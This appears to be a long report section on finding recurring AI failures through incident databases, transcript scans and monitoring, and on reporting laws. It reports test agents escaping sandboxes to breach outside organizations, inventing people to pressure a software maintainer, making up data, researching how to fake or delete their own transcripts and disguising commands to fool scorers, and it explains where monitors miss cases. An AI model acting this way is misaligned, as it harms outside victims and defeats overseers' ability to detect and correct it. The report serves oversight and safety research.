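The MIT tracker helps sort the AI Incident Database's records but adds no new cases, so a failure that appears in both collections still has only one source. The tracker's accuracy is also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the tracker's language models agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article has not yet been published. According to the tracker's main page, a systematic validation study is unfinished.

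Even accurate classification can produce a misleading trend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. AI systems may have become more reliable, but a surge in deepfake reports would lower that share even if reliability had not changed. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents.

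### From harms back to failures

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues used incident records to trace harms back to the failures behind them. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a similar repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it selects entries automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

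Two researchers practiced on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure that seemed to have contributed. Their final list had 14 failure modes. The table shows the nine most common, and an incident can appear in more than one row.

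| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 56 | 11% |
| Output that fails to meet users' expectations | 36 | 7% |
| Poor training data | 25 | 5% |
| Improper use, such as failing to check professional work | 23 | 5% |
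| Weakness against adversarial prompts | 19 | 4% |
| Failed safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |

301 incidents involved a failure in how people used the AI, and 118 involved a failure in its development or evaluation. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. A benchmark that only tests whether a model answers its users correctly would miss most of this harm.

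The counts reflect what an outsider can learn from a news story. The figure of 13 for failed guardrails is probably too low, because malicious deepfakes may also have got past unreported safeguards. When the reports were unclear, the researchers assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the advice as wrong without knowing whether it was. They also caution that the links between failures and harms are correlations.

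Still, two of their findings are useful for dealing with shared failures. Invented legal cases reached a court only when a model made them up and the user didn't check them, so preventing either failure would have prevented the harm. Whenever the researchers could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Many separate apps may therefore get the same harmful ability from a few freely available models.

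### What the counts leave out

Which incidents enter a database depends partly on what interests journalists and editors. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched older local coverage for more. The search preserved cases the international press had missed, but Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

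Li, Bickersteth and colleagues expect sensational harms such as deepfakes to be overreported, and problems that companies find during development to be underreported. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that AI developers and users report too few incidents. Developers' private records contain some of the missing cases.

Many reports also don't name the model. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a collection of published reports of cyberattacks that used AI, had 289 entries in November 2026, and 170 of them did not name a model. These cases can't be assigned to a row of the failure matrix. If ten unnamed chatbots give the same dangerous advice, they might run on ten different models or all on the same one.

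An incident database can list the same event more than once. On October 3 and 4, 2026, the OECD's monitor created separate entries for what appears to be the same deepfake of the actress Janhvi Kapoor. It also had three overlapping entries about cyberattacks on South Korean financial companies, two of which mention the same leak of 146 loan agents' details. The OECD uses a language model to compare each new event with the ten most similar ones and try to merge duplicates, but it warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

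A single entry can also cover many failures. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an automated moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake, while another concerns a robotaxi that hit a car door. Counting entries gives these two cases equal weight.

Finally, none of these collections records how many times people used the systems without trouble. The *AI Hacking Incidents* collection has 27 attacks from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from the first ten and a half months of 2026. The count may be rising because attackers are using AI more or because investigators are getting better at noticing it. Without a count of total uses, nobody can tell whether attacks per use have risen.

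### Incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about events important to their business, so their filings might fill some of these gaps. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often they could find already public incidents in these filings.

The researchers began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific mention they found.

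| Most specific mention | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain. A second coder disagreed about all three incidents in the second row, and a later review moved one of them to the first. Even if all seven incidents in these rows count as disclosed, they are only 2.3% of the total. To check whether their search had missed any mentions, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents and found no mentions.

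The general language was often only loosely related to the incident. It covered both the technology and the kind of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest. Among the incidents that companies did disclose, Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving unit, Cruise. No filing mentioned any of the 57 incidents involving generative-AI errors, even as a lawsuit.

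These results show that financial filings are a poor place to look for shared failures. An investor may learn that several companies consider chatbot errors a risk without learning which of them have had any. The results don't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. Under securities law, disclosure depends on whether an event matters to investors, and an embarrassing chatbot error at Alphabet may not. The study also started from public incidents, so it cannot measure how many stayed secret.

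### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Drug regulators have a similar problem with missing denominators. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Regulators therefore look for signals, meaning patterns that justify closer investigation. One common tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one side effect with the same share for other drugs.

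The method also works for model families, meaning related models from one developer, such as the GPT or Claude models. The ratio is:

PRR = (a / A) / (b / B)

Here A is the number of reports about one model family, and a is how many of them concern a particular failure. B and b are the same counts for all other families. Suppose the failure is inventing citations:

| | Reports of invented citations | All reports | Share |
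|---|---|---|---|
| One model family | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| All other families | 60 | 600 | 10% |

The ratio is 30% / 10%, or 3, so invented citations make up three times as large a share of this family's reports as of the others'. If the reports are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the difference is statistically significant. This example meets all three conditions.

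But the family does not necessarily invent citations three times as often, or in 30% of its answers. The 100 in the table is a number of reports, and people rarely report an answer that was fine. If people had used this family 300 million times and the others 100 million times in total, this family would have the lower reported rate despite its worrying ratio, with 0.1 reports of invented citations per million uses compared with 0.6 for the others.

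The ratio also depends on what else people report. Suppose this family cannot generate images, and 400 of the 600 reports about the others concern deepfakes. Without the deepfakes, invented citations make up 60 of the others' remaining 200 reports, which is also 30%, and the ratio falls to 1. Duplicates can also inflate the ratio. If 20 of the family's 30 reports were repeats of one famous court case, removing them would leave 10 reports out of 80, and the ratio would be 1.25. The ratio might also be high because lawyers prefer this family, since judges are more likely than most readers to check a citation.

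The ratio cannot detect a failure that every family shares equally, which is a more serious weakness for anyone looking for recurring failures. If invented citations made up 30 of this family's 100 reports and 180 of the others' 600, both shares would be 30%. The ratio would be 1, giving no signal, although the failure would be more widespread than in the first example.

Invented citations may well be such a failure. Atherton's list includes entries on court documents with false citations or quotations reportedly produced by Claude, ChatGPT and Westlaw's CoCounsel. These are three products but possibly only two model families, since the CoCounsel entry's title doesn't name the underlying model. To find shared failures, a tester should therefore also count how many families have reports of the same problem, whatever the ratio. In either case, the tester should then give every family the same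 legal research questions, look up each citation in the answers, and divide the number of invented citations by the total.

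## Searching records and monitoring systems continuously

AI companies keep private transcripts of failures that journalists never hear about, and these can fill some of the gaps in the incident databases. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organizations during cybersecurity tests. Together, their investigations are a reasonable test of how a joint search for one failure would work, although nobody planned them as one.

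### How the incidents came to light

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the first public report of the breach. It announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents were OpenAI's, and they were taking a hacking test with their safeguards reduced.

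Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on June 27, which OpenAI staff traced to test agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Stopping it might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that reached Hugging Face in July got out by a different route. But OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although other employees had seen it.

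| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool alerts OpenAI, and staff let the test continue |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its records and finds three incidents |
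| July 28 | AISI notices unusual data transfers during a test |
| August | Anthropic finds a fourth incident |
| September | Anthropic reports a scan of about 481 million transcripts |

After OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have accessed the internet, and found the three incidents within a day. By the time Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A company therefore can't rely on victims to report what its models do.

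AISI's *Incident Report* describes a discovery made through ordinary network security. The security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down the tests within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

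### What each search missed

| | First sign of trouble | Time from behavior to discovery | What the organization missed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security alert | Eight days | Misbehavior in other runs, some of it months older |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months | One incident, in transcripts it had not searched |
| AISI | Unusual network traffic | Up to three days | Actions in other runs, until staff read the transcripts |

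OpenAI's eight days are counted from the start of the breach. Counting from the June alert would give 22 days, although the agents had not yet reached Hugging Face at the time of that alert.

Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search missed it because the AI agent Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. No judge model had read those transcripts, so a better judge would not have caught the incident.

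Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of agents that worked for other agents. It reports finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones. In a separate review of its recent internal tests, Anthropic had found several sandboxes with faulty settings that models had exploited, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

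AISI caught its incident quickly partly because one agent used a conspicuous service. An agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert. AISI says its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

All three organizations searched for much the same failure, an agent reaching systems outside a hacking test. They would have been less likely to find failures that leave no trace on a network. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced training data with zeros without involving any outside system, so a scan for web addresses would have missed it.

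### A shared failure or a shared test

In these incidents, models from two competing developers attacked real targets in tests run by several organizations. But the tests also had a lot in common, so the incidents may be weaker evidence of a recurring failure than they first appear.

Irregular, an evaluation company, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI (2026) describes another incident in Irregular's tests, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website. The model had been looking for a fictional target that happened to share the site's name. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a faulty setting had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company under almost the same conditions.

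In a failure matrix, the OpenAI and Anthropic models would both get a 1 for this test. But a single mistake in the test environment made both failures possible, and if Irregular had given the same test to ten more developers, it might have produced ten more failures. Those failures would be useful evidence about how models behave when a test contradicts itself, but poor evidence that the ten developers had each made a similar mistake in training.

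The faulty setting doesn't fully explain the attacks, because a model can find an open connection and not use it. In Anthropic's later simulations of the situation, some models did harm much more often than others, which suggests that the model matters too. To separate the two influences, a tester would run several developers' models in environments from at least two builders, with the same contradictory instructions and only simulated targets. If a model attacks in more than one builder's environment, the behavior doesn't depend on one builder's mistakes.

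AISI's runs provide some of this evidence, because AISI ran its own test and deliberately enabled internet access. Only two of the seven models it tested took unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The five other models averaged only about nine runs each. A model with no failures in nine runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 30%, so the table doesn't show that the failure is specific to Mythos 5.

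The test itself also contributed. The agents had no instructions about how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push agents toward rule-breaking, but some agents broke the rules even when they had enough information to solve the task properly.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so the one OpenAI run in the table resulted partly from an earlier run by a different model. The intervals above are too narrow because they assume independence. Testers can keep runs independent by giving each one a fresh environment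 and removing anything earlier agents left behind, but removal is hard when agents can post on the public internet.

The main evidence for a shared failure is that agents went beyond the limits of the exercise in three test environments with different faults: OpenAI's own, Irregular's and AISI's. However, all three sets of tests involved hacking tasks and reduced safeguards. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) provides evidence from other kinds of work. In one case, a model that couldn't retrieve some earnings data searched public code for other people's access keys and then made the data up. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to a public site despite instructions to use only local files.

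These cases suggest that OpenAI's models also work around obstacles in office tasks. The cases don't show how often this happens, and none of the accounts identifies a misbehaving model from a third developer.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, including agents escaping from sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitors. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said the total could grow much larger.

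Mills's figure and Anthropic's count of four incidents in 481 million transcripts cover different things. Anthropic counted successful intrusions into real systems. Mills's figure includes any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, even a failed attempt. Most of these episodes had caused no known harm, and some came from deliberate red-teaming.

The total also has no clear denominator. Mills notes that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If there were 20,000 episodes, they would be 4% of 500,000 test runs but only 0.004% of 481 million transcripts. To use the total as evidence about recurrence, the companies would have to sort the episodes by failure mode and model version, separate out the red-teaming, and count the runs in which each failure could have happened.

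### The arithmetic of a two-stage scan

Reading 481 million transcripts closely would be extremely expensive, so Anthropic scanned them in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

A scan like this misses a case if either stage misses it. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of real cases, and the second catches 90% of those it receives. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, so they miss 14.5%, or about one case in seven.

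The multiplication works only if the 90% refers to cases that have already passed the first stage. If a tester measured each stage separately on all the cases, the combined miss rate could be from 10% to 15%. It would be 10% if the second stage also missed everything the first one missed, and 15% if the two stages missed entirely different cases.

The first stage misses some cases, but it greatly reduces the work and the number of false alarms. The table shows what happens to 100 million transcripts containing 1,000 real cases. The first stage wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts, and the second wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones it receives.

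| | Real cases | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 1,000 | About 100 million |
| After the first stage | 950 | About 2 million |
| After the second stage | 855 | About 2,000 |

About 30% of the final flags are real. If the second stage had read everything, it would have read 50 times as much and caught 900 cases instead of 855, but it would also have flagged about 100,000 harmless transcripts, and fewer than 1% of its flags would have been real. The actual advantage of using two stages is probably smaller than this, because harmless transcripts that pass the first stage tend to look suspicious, so the second stage is more likely to flag them.

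A false-alarm rate that hardly matters in a small test can overwhelm reviewers in a large one. At a rate of 0.1%, a search of 141,000 transcripts would produce about 141 false alarms, and a search of 481 million would produce about 481,000. If a person needed five minutes to dismiss each one, the false alarms from the larger search would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. By comparison, Anthropic's four known incidents involved only seven runs.

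### Estimating what a scan missed

Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again. This is reassuring but weak evidence that it would find others. By Wilson's formula, four detections out of four are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 51%. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents before it began the scan, so it may have designed the scan to suit them.

Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts gives only a loose limit on how many real cases were missed. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and find nothing, the upper limit on the rate of real cases is about 0.13%. Anthropic's first stage rejected 472 million transcripts, so about 600,000 real cases could still be among them.

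Two searches that use different methods can give a rough estimate of how many cases both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the first search finds a cases, the second finds b, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = a × b / m

Suppose the first search finds 60 cases and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the first one's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 80 different cases, so they probably missed about 20.

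This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same cases, which is likely when similar models read the records. For example, the reasoning that misled one of Anthropic's monitors about Mythos 5's attack could also mislead a second monitor. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its later scan found the same three plus one more. The formula gives a total of four, which would mean that none are missing, but the numbers are tiny and the second search built on the first.

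A more direct check is to plant transcripts of known failures among the real ones and count how many reach a person. Counting only those the first monitor flags would overestimate the detection rate if later stages discard some. The planted transcripts also have to resemble what a misbehaving model would do. If they are too obvious, the monitors will do better on them than on real cases.

### What continuous monitoring needs

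The searches of 2026 mostly covered runs that had ended weeks or months earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, because a reviewer who reads a random 5% of runs has about a 30% chance of seeing at least one of seven affected runs.

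Continuous monitoring means checking every run as it happens or soon after. It depends on complete logs, and Anthropic's fourth incident shows how easily a set of logs can go missing. A company can look for gaps by comparing its transcripts with its records of computer use and looking into any run that used computing time but left no transcript. Outside partners also have to provide logs, because some of the riskiest tests run on their machines.

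Each log should also record the exact model version, the system prompt, the harness, the agent's permissions and the safeguards in force. The name "Opus 4.6" is not enough when the misbehaving model was an early version that differed from the released one. Without these details, an analyst can't tell whether two runs belong in the same row of the failure matrix, or whether a failure disappeared because the model improved or because somebody switched a filter back on.

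Comparing several developers' models is much easier if the logs share a format. Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, records each run's model, settings, messages, tool calls and scores in the same format whichever company made the model. Scout, a companion tool, runs scanners over large collections of transcripts. A scanner can be a simple text search or a question that a language model answers about each transcript, such as whether the agent contacted anything outside the test. A tester can combine these in a two-stage scan, with the text search first and the language model second.

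Two companies that use a shared format could compare results without giving each other access to their transcripts. Each would run the same scanner on its own records and share only the number of flagged runs, the total number of runs and the scanner's error rates. This would be closer to a population-wide search than anything that happened in 2026, when each organization chose its own definition of an incident. Outside investigators could also apply one standard across companies. METR and the research group Redwood Research have assessed OpenAI's incident. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate its four incidents and is discussing a review with AISI.

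An automated monitor that runs live can block a harmful action, but it has to decide quickly and without a record of what the agent does next. Offline monitors review the whole transcript afterward, when the damage may already be done. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors for tests | Caught the behavior reliably |
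| Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's filter on dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have caught two and missed Mythos 5's |

These results probably overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic built some of them after learning about the incidents. They still show why a company should use several kinds of monitors. The offline monitors had access to more information, including the model's reasoning, but in Mythos 5's case that reasoning misled them.

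Anthropic now wants monitors to be given the limits of each exercise, because scanning a network may be part of an agent's job in one test and against the rules in another. A monitor without information about which systems are in scope can't reliably distinguish the two. When Anthropic's new live monitor flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

People can still make the wrong decision. OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and let the test continue. At Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and the environments stayed in use. If people recognize 90% of the real cases that reach them, the two-stage scan described earlier catches 77% instead of 85.5%.

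Long lists of false alarms probably make reviewers more likely to dismiss real failures, because they learn to expect each flag to be false. A second person could recheck a sample of dismissed flags. Whoever receives an urgent alert needs the authority to stop a run. When to tell people outside the company depends on reporting rules.

### Repeating tests after an update

An update can bring back an old failure or create a new one, so a developer should rerun the same tests on each version. A tester needs about 2,300 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 runs on each, the most likely result is one failure before the update and two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

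Developers also update their monitors, which can create false trends. Suppose the old monitor flagged 2% of the old model's runs and a new monitor flags 3% of the new model's. The new model may be worse, or the new monitor may be more sensitive. To find out, developers can run the new monitor on the old transcripts. If it flags 3% of those too, the new model is probably no worse than the old one. This is a good reason to keep old transcripts even after reviewing them.

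Some failures appear only after people start to use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full series of actions in a task, before restoring access to some users. A monitor that judges one step at a time might let an agent look up a password, open a connection and copy a file, because each step could be harmless by itself.

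### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers of monitoring that OpenAI was using on its internal agents by late October 2026. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations instead of its words. A language model then acts as a reviewer, an AI agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. This is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse.

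Layers let a company run checks that need little computing power widely and more demanding ones sparingly, as in Anthropic's two-stage scan. But each added layer is another place where a real case can be missed. If four successive layers each passed on 95% of the real cases they received, only about 81% would reach a person. OpenAI tries to measure such losses by testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and by auditing current traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only failures that somebody has already noticed.

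Outside testers Rein and Kaufman found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21 (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

Developers can also weaken monitoring by using it carelessly in training. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning, it may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to stop writing down its intentions. The number of flags would fall either way. For this reason, OpenAI tries to monitor agents without rewarding them for hiding, and Anthropic adapted its live classifier before using it in training. Anthropic had previously found that some of its training runs accidentally took models' written reasoning into account, and it rebuilt part of its training software to make this less likely.

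If several developers made this mistake, their monitors could all report fewer failures while the failures continued. A monitor that is not used in training, preferably one based on another developer's model, gives some protection against this.

Monitoring is only useful if somebody can act on it in time. In July, OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only days after they had breached Hugging Face. The approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines close monitoring of internal use with sandboxes and safeguards that block dangerous actions. These safeguards can stop an action before anyone reads an alert.

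### Searching users' conversations

Conversations with the public provide much more evidence than internal tests, but they are also more sensitive. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and families, so a company can't simply let analysts search every conversation for failures.

In 2024, Anthropic described one solution, a system called Clio. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, another model describes each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. Analysts see each group's size and a description, such as "users asking for help with tax forms", instead of anyone's conversation.

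The minimum group size protects users but hides rare failures. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations on a service that handles 100 million a day, and the system shows only groups of at least 50. Even if the system recognized every case and put them all in one group, the failure would take about five days to appear. If it grouped conversations by what users wanted, the cases could be spread across topics such as taxes, travel and cooking, and the failure might never appear. To find such failures, an analyst would need to group conversations by what went wrong, which requires a model that can recognize the failures.

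*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown failures from how users respond in real conversations. A reasoning model uses the user's response to detect that something went wrong and then to work out what it was. The method's main advantage over a benchmark is that it doesn't need a list of failures in advance.

Monitoring user complaints works best for failures that users notice and dislike. A user whose code doesn't run will probably complain, but one who receives an invented court citation may accept it and thank the chatbot. Sycophancy is even harder to detect this way because users often like it, so several companies that rely mainly on complaints could all miss it.

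## Rules for reporting and investigating failures across companies

Even a company that monitors its systems well sees only its own cases, so a failure shared by many companies can look like a one-off to each of them. Suppose agents delete their own logs once in 50,000 runs, whichever developer made them, and ten developers each do 20,000 runs a month. Each developer has about a 6% chance of seeing the failure at least twice in a month, while someone who could read all ten developers' records would have a 91% chance.

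Different companies may also hold the records of a single event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies had to combine what each knew to understand the whole attack, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) points out.

Pooling reports works only if they contain enough detail for somebody to match them.

| What a report needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
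| What the system did, step by step | Nobody can tell whether two companies met the same failure |
| The exact model version | People blame a released model for an early version's fault |
| Instructions, tools, safeguards and who built the test | Two incidents in one faulty test look like two faulty models |
| Number of runs | Nobody can calculate a rate |
| The suspected cause and the evidence for it | Other companies search for the wrong thing |
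| The repair and whether it worked | Other companies copy a repair that failed |

The third row mattered in 2026, because the evaluation company Irregular had built the tests behind incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

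| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What triggers a report | Serious harm to people, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment, and serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
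| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state oversight office |

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the two American laws and a third in Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

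Legislators narrowed SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). Among other changes, they limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A report under the state laws needs little more than the date and a short summary, so it could comply and still lack most of what another company would need. Reports under the EU's code cover more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains that large developers must also separately send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential.

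Little of this information reaches other developers. California is due to publish anonymized totals once a year from 2027, but these may be too late and too general to help a company whose agents have the same fault. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Mills reports that the White House's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for public incident reporting when officials presented it to industry in August 2026.

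### How the laws applied to the Hugging Face breach

On August 10, 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could have qualified only under the category for deception.

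Arnold and Llerena had gone through that category in July. They thought the breach arguably met the condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They doubted that the breach showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They could not tell whether it met the condition about deception, because nobody had yet disclosed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

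The evidence came on August 26, when *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit and delete their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts, so a lawyer could still dispute whether they were deceiving OpenAI. The finding also appeared 16 days after the state had given its view, and it came from an investigation that no law required. A rule that requires a report only when there is proof of deception will miss cases that only an investigation can reveal.

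SB 53 also did not cover incidents at other companies. Mission Local reports that Meta and Anthropic have both disclosed AI systems gaining unauthorized access to outside organizations. Three developers have now had some version of this failure, and the public learned of all three without California's reporting law.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

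OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share their lessons with the rest of the industry. A notice to the EU also won't necessarily reach California's authorities. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries only after the two sides sign a confidentiality agreement.

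### Warnings between developers

Companies can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes this information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and argues that a single mechanism built for all three will do each badly. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an information-sharing agreement that covers exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

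Companies could use the agreement to warn each other about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. It seems a poor fit for sycophancy or invented court citations, because it covers only national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the companies' practices and found it unclear how much they use the agreement.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a more open system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing from how security researchers report software bugs. Outside researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. Every developer would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue people who tested in good faith. A shared coordination center would pass each report to all the companies whose systems might have the flaw.

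The center is the most important part for recurring failures. In a Gray Swan competition, one participant's near-identical attacks worked against nine models. Someone who found such an attack outside a competition would have to contact each developer separately, and might not think to try the other models. A center could run the attack on every major system and fill in a column of the failure matrix.

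The center would also hold a list of attacks that still work, which would make it a target for hackers. Choosing when to publish is harder than with one company, because the developers will finish their repairs at different times. If the center publishes when the first developer is ready, it exposes the others' users, and if it waits for the last, one slow company can delay the warning to everyone else.

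### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong in 2026.

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The message board that OpenAI staff traced in June had not yet harmed any outsider |
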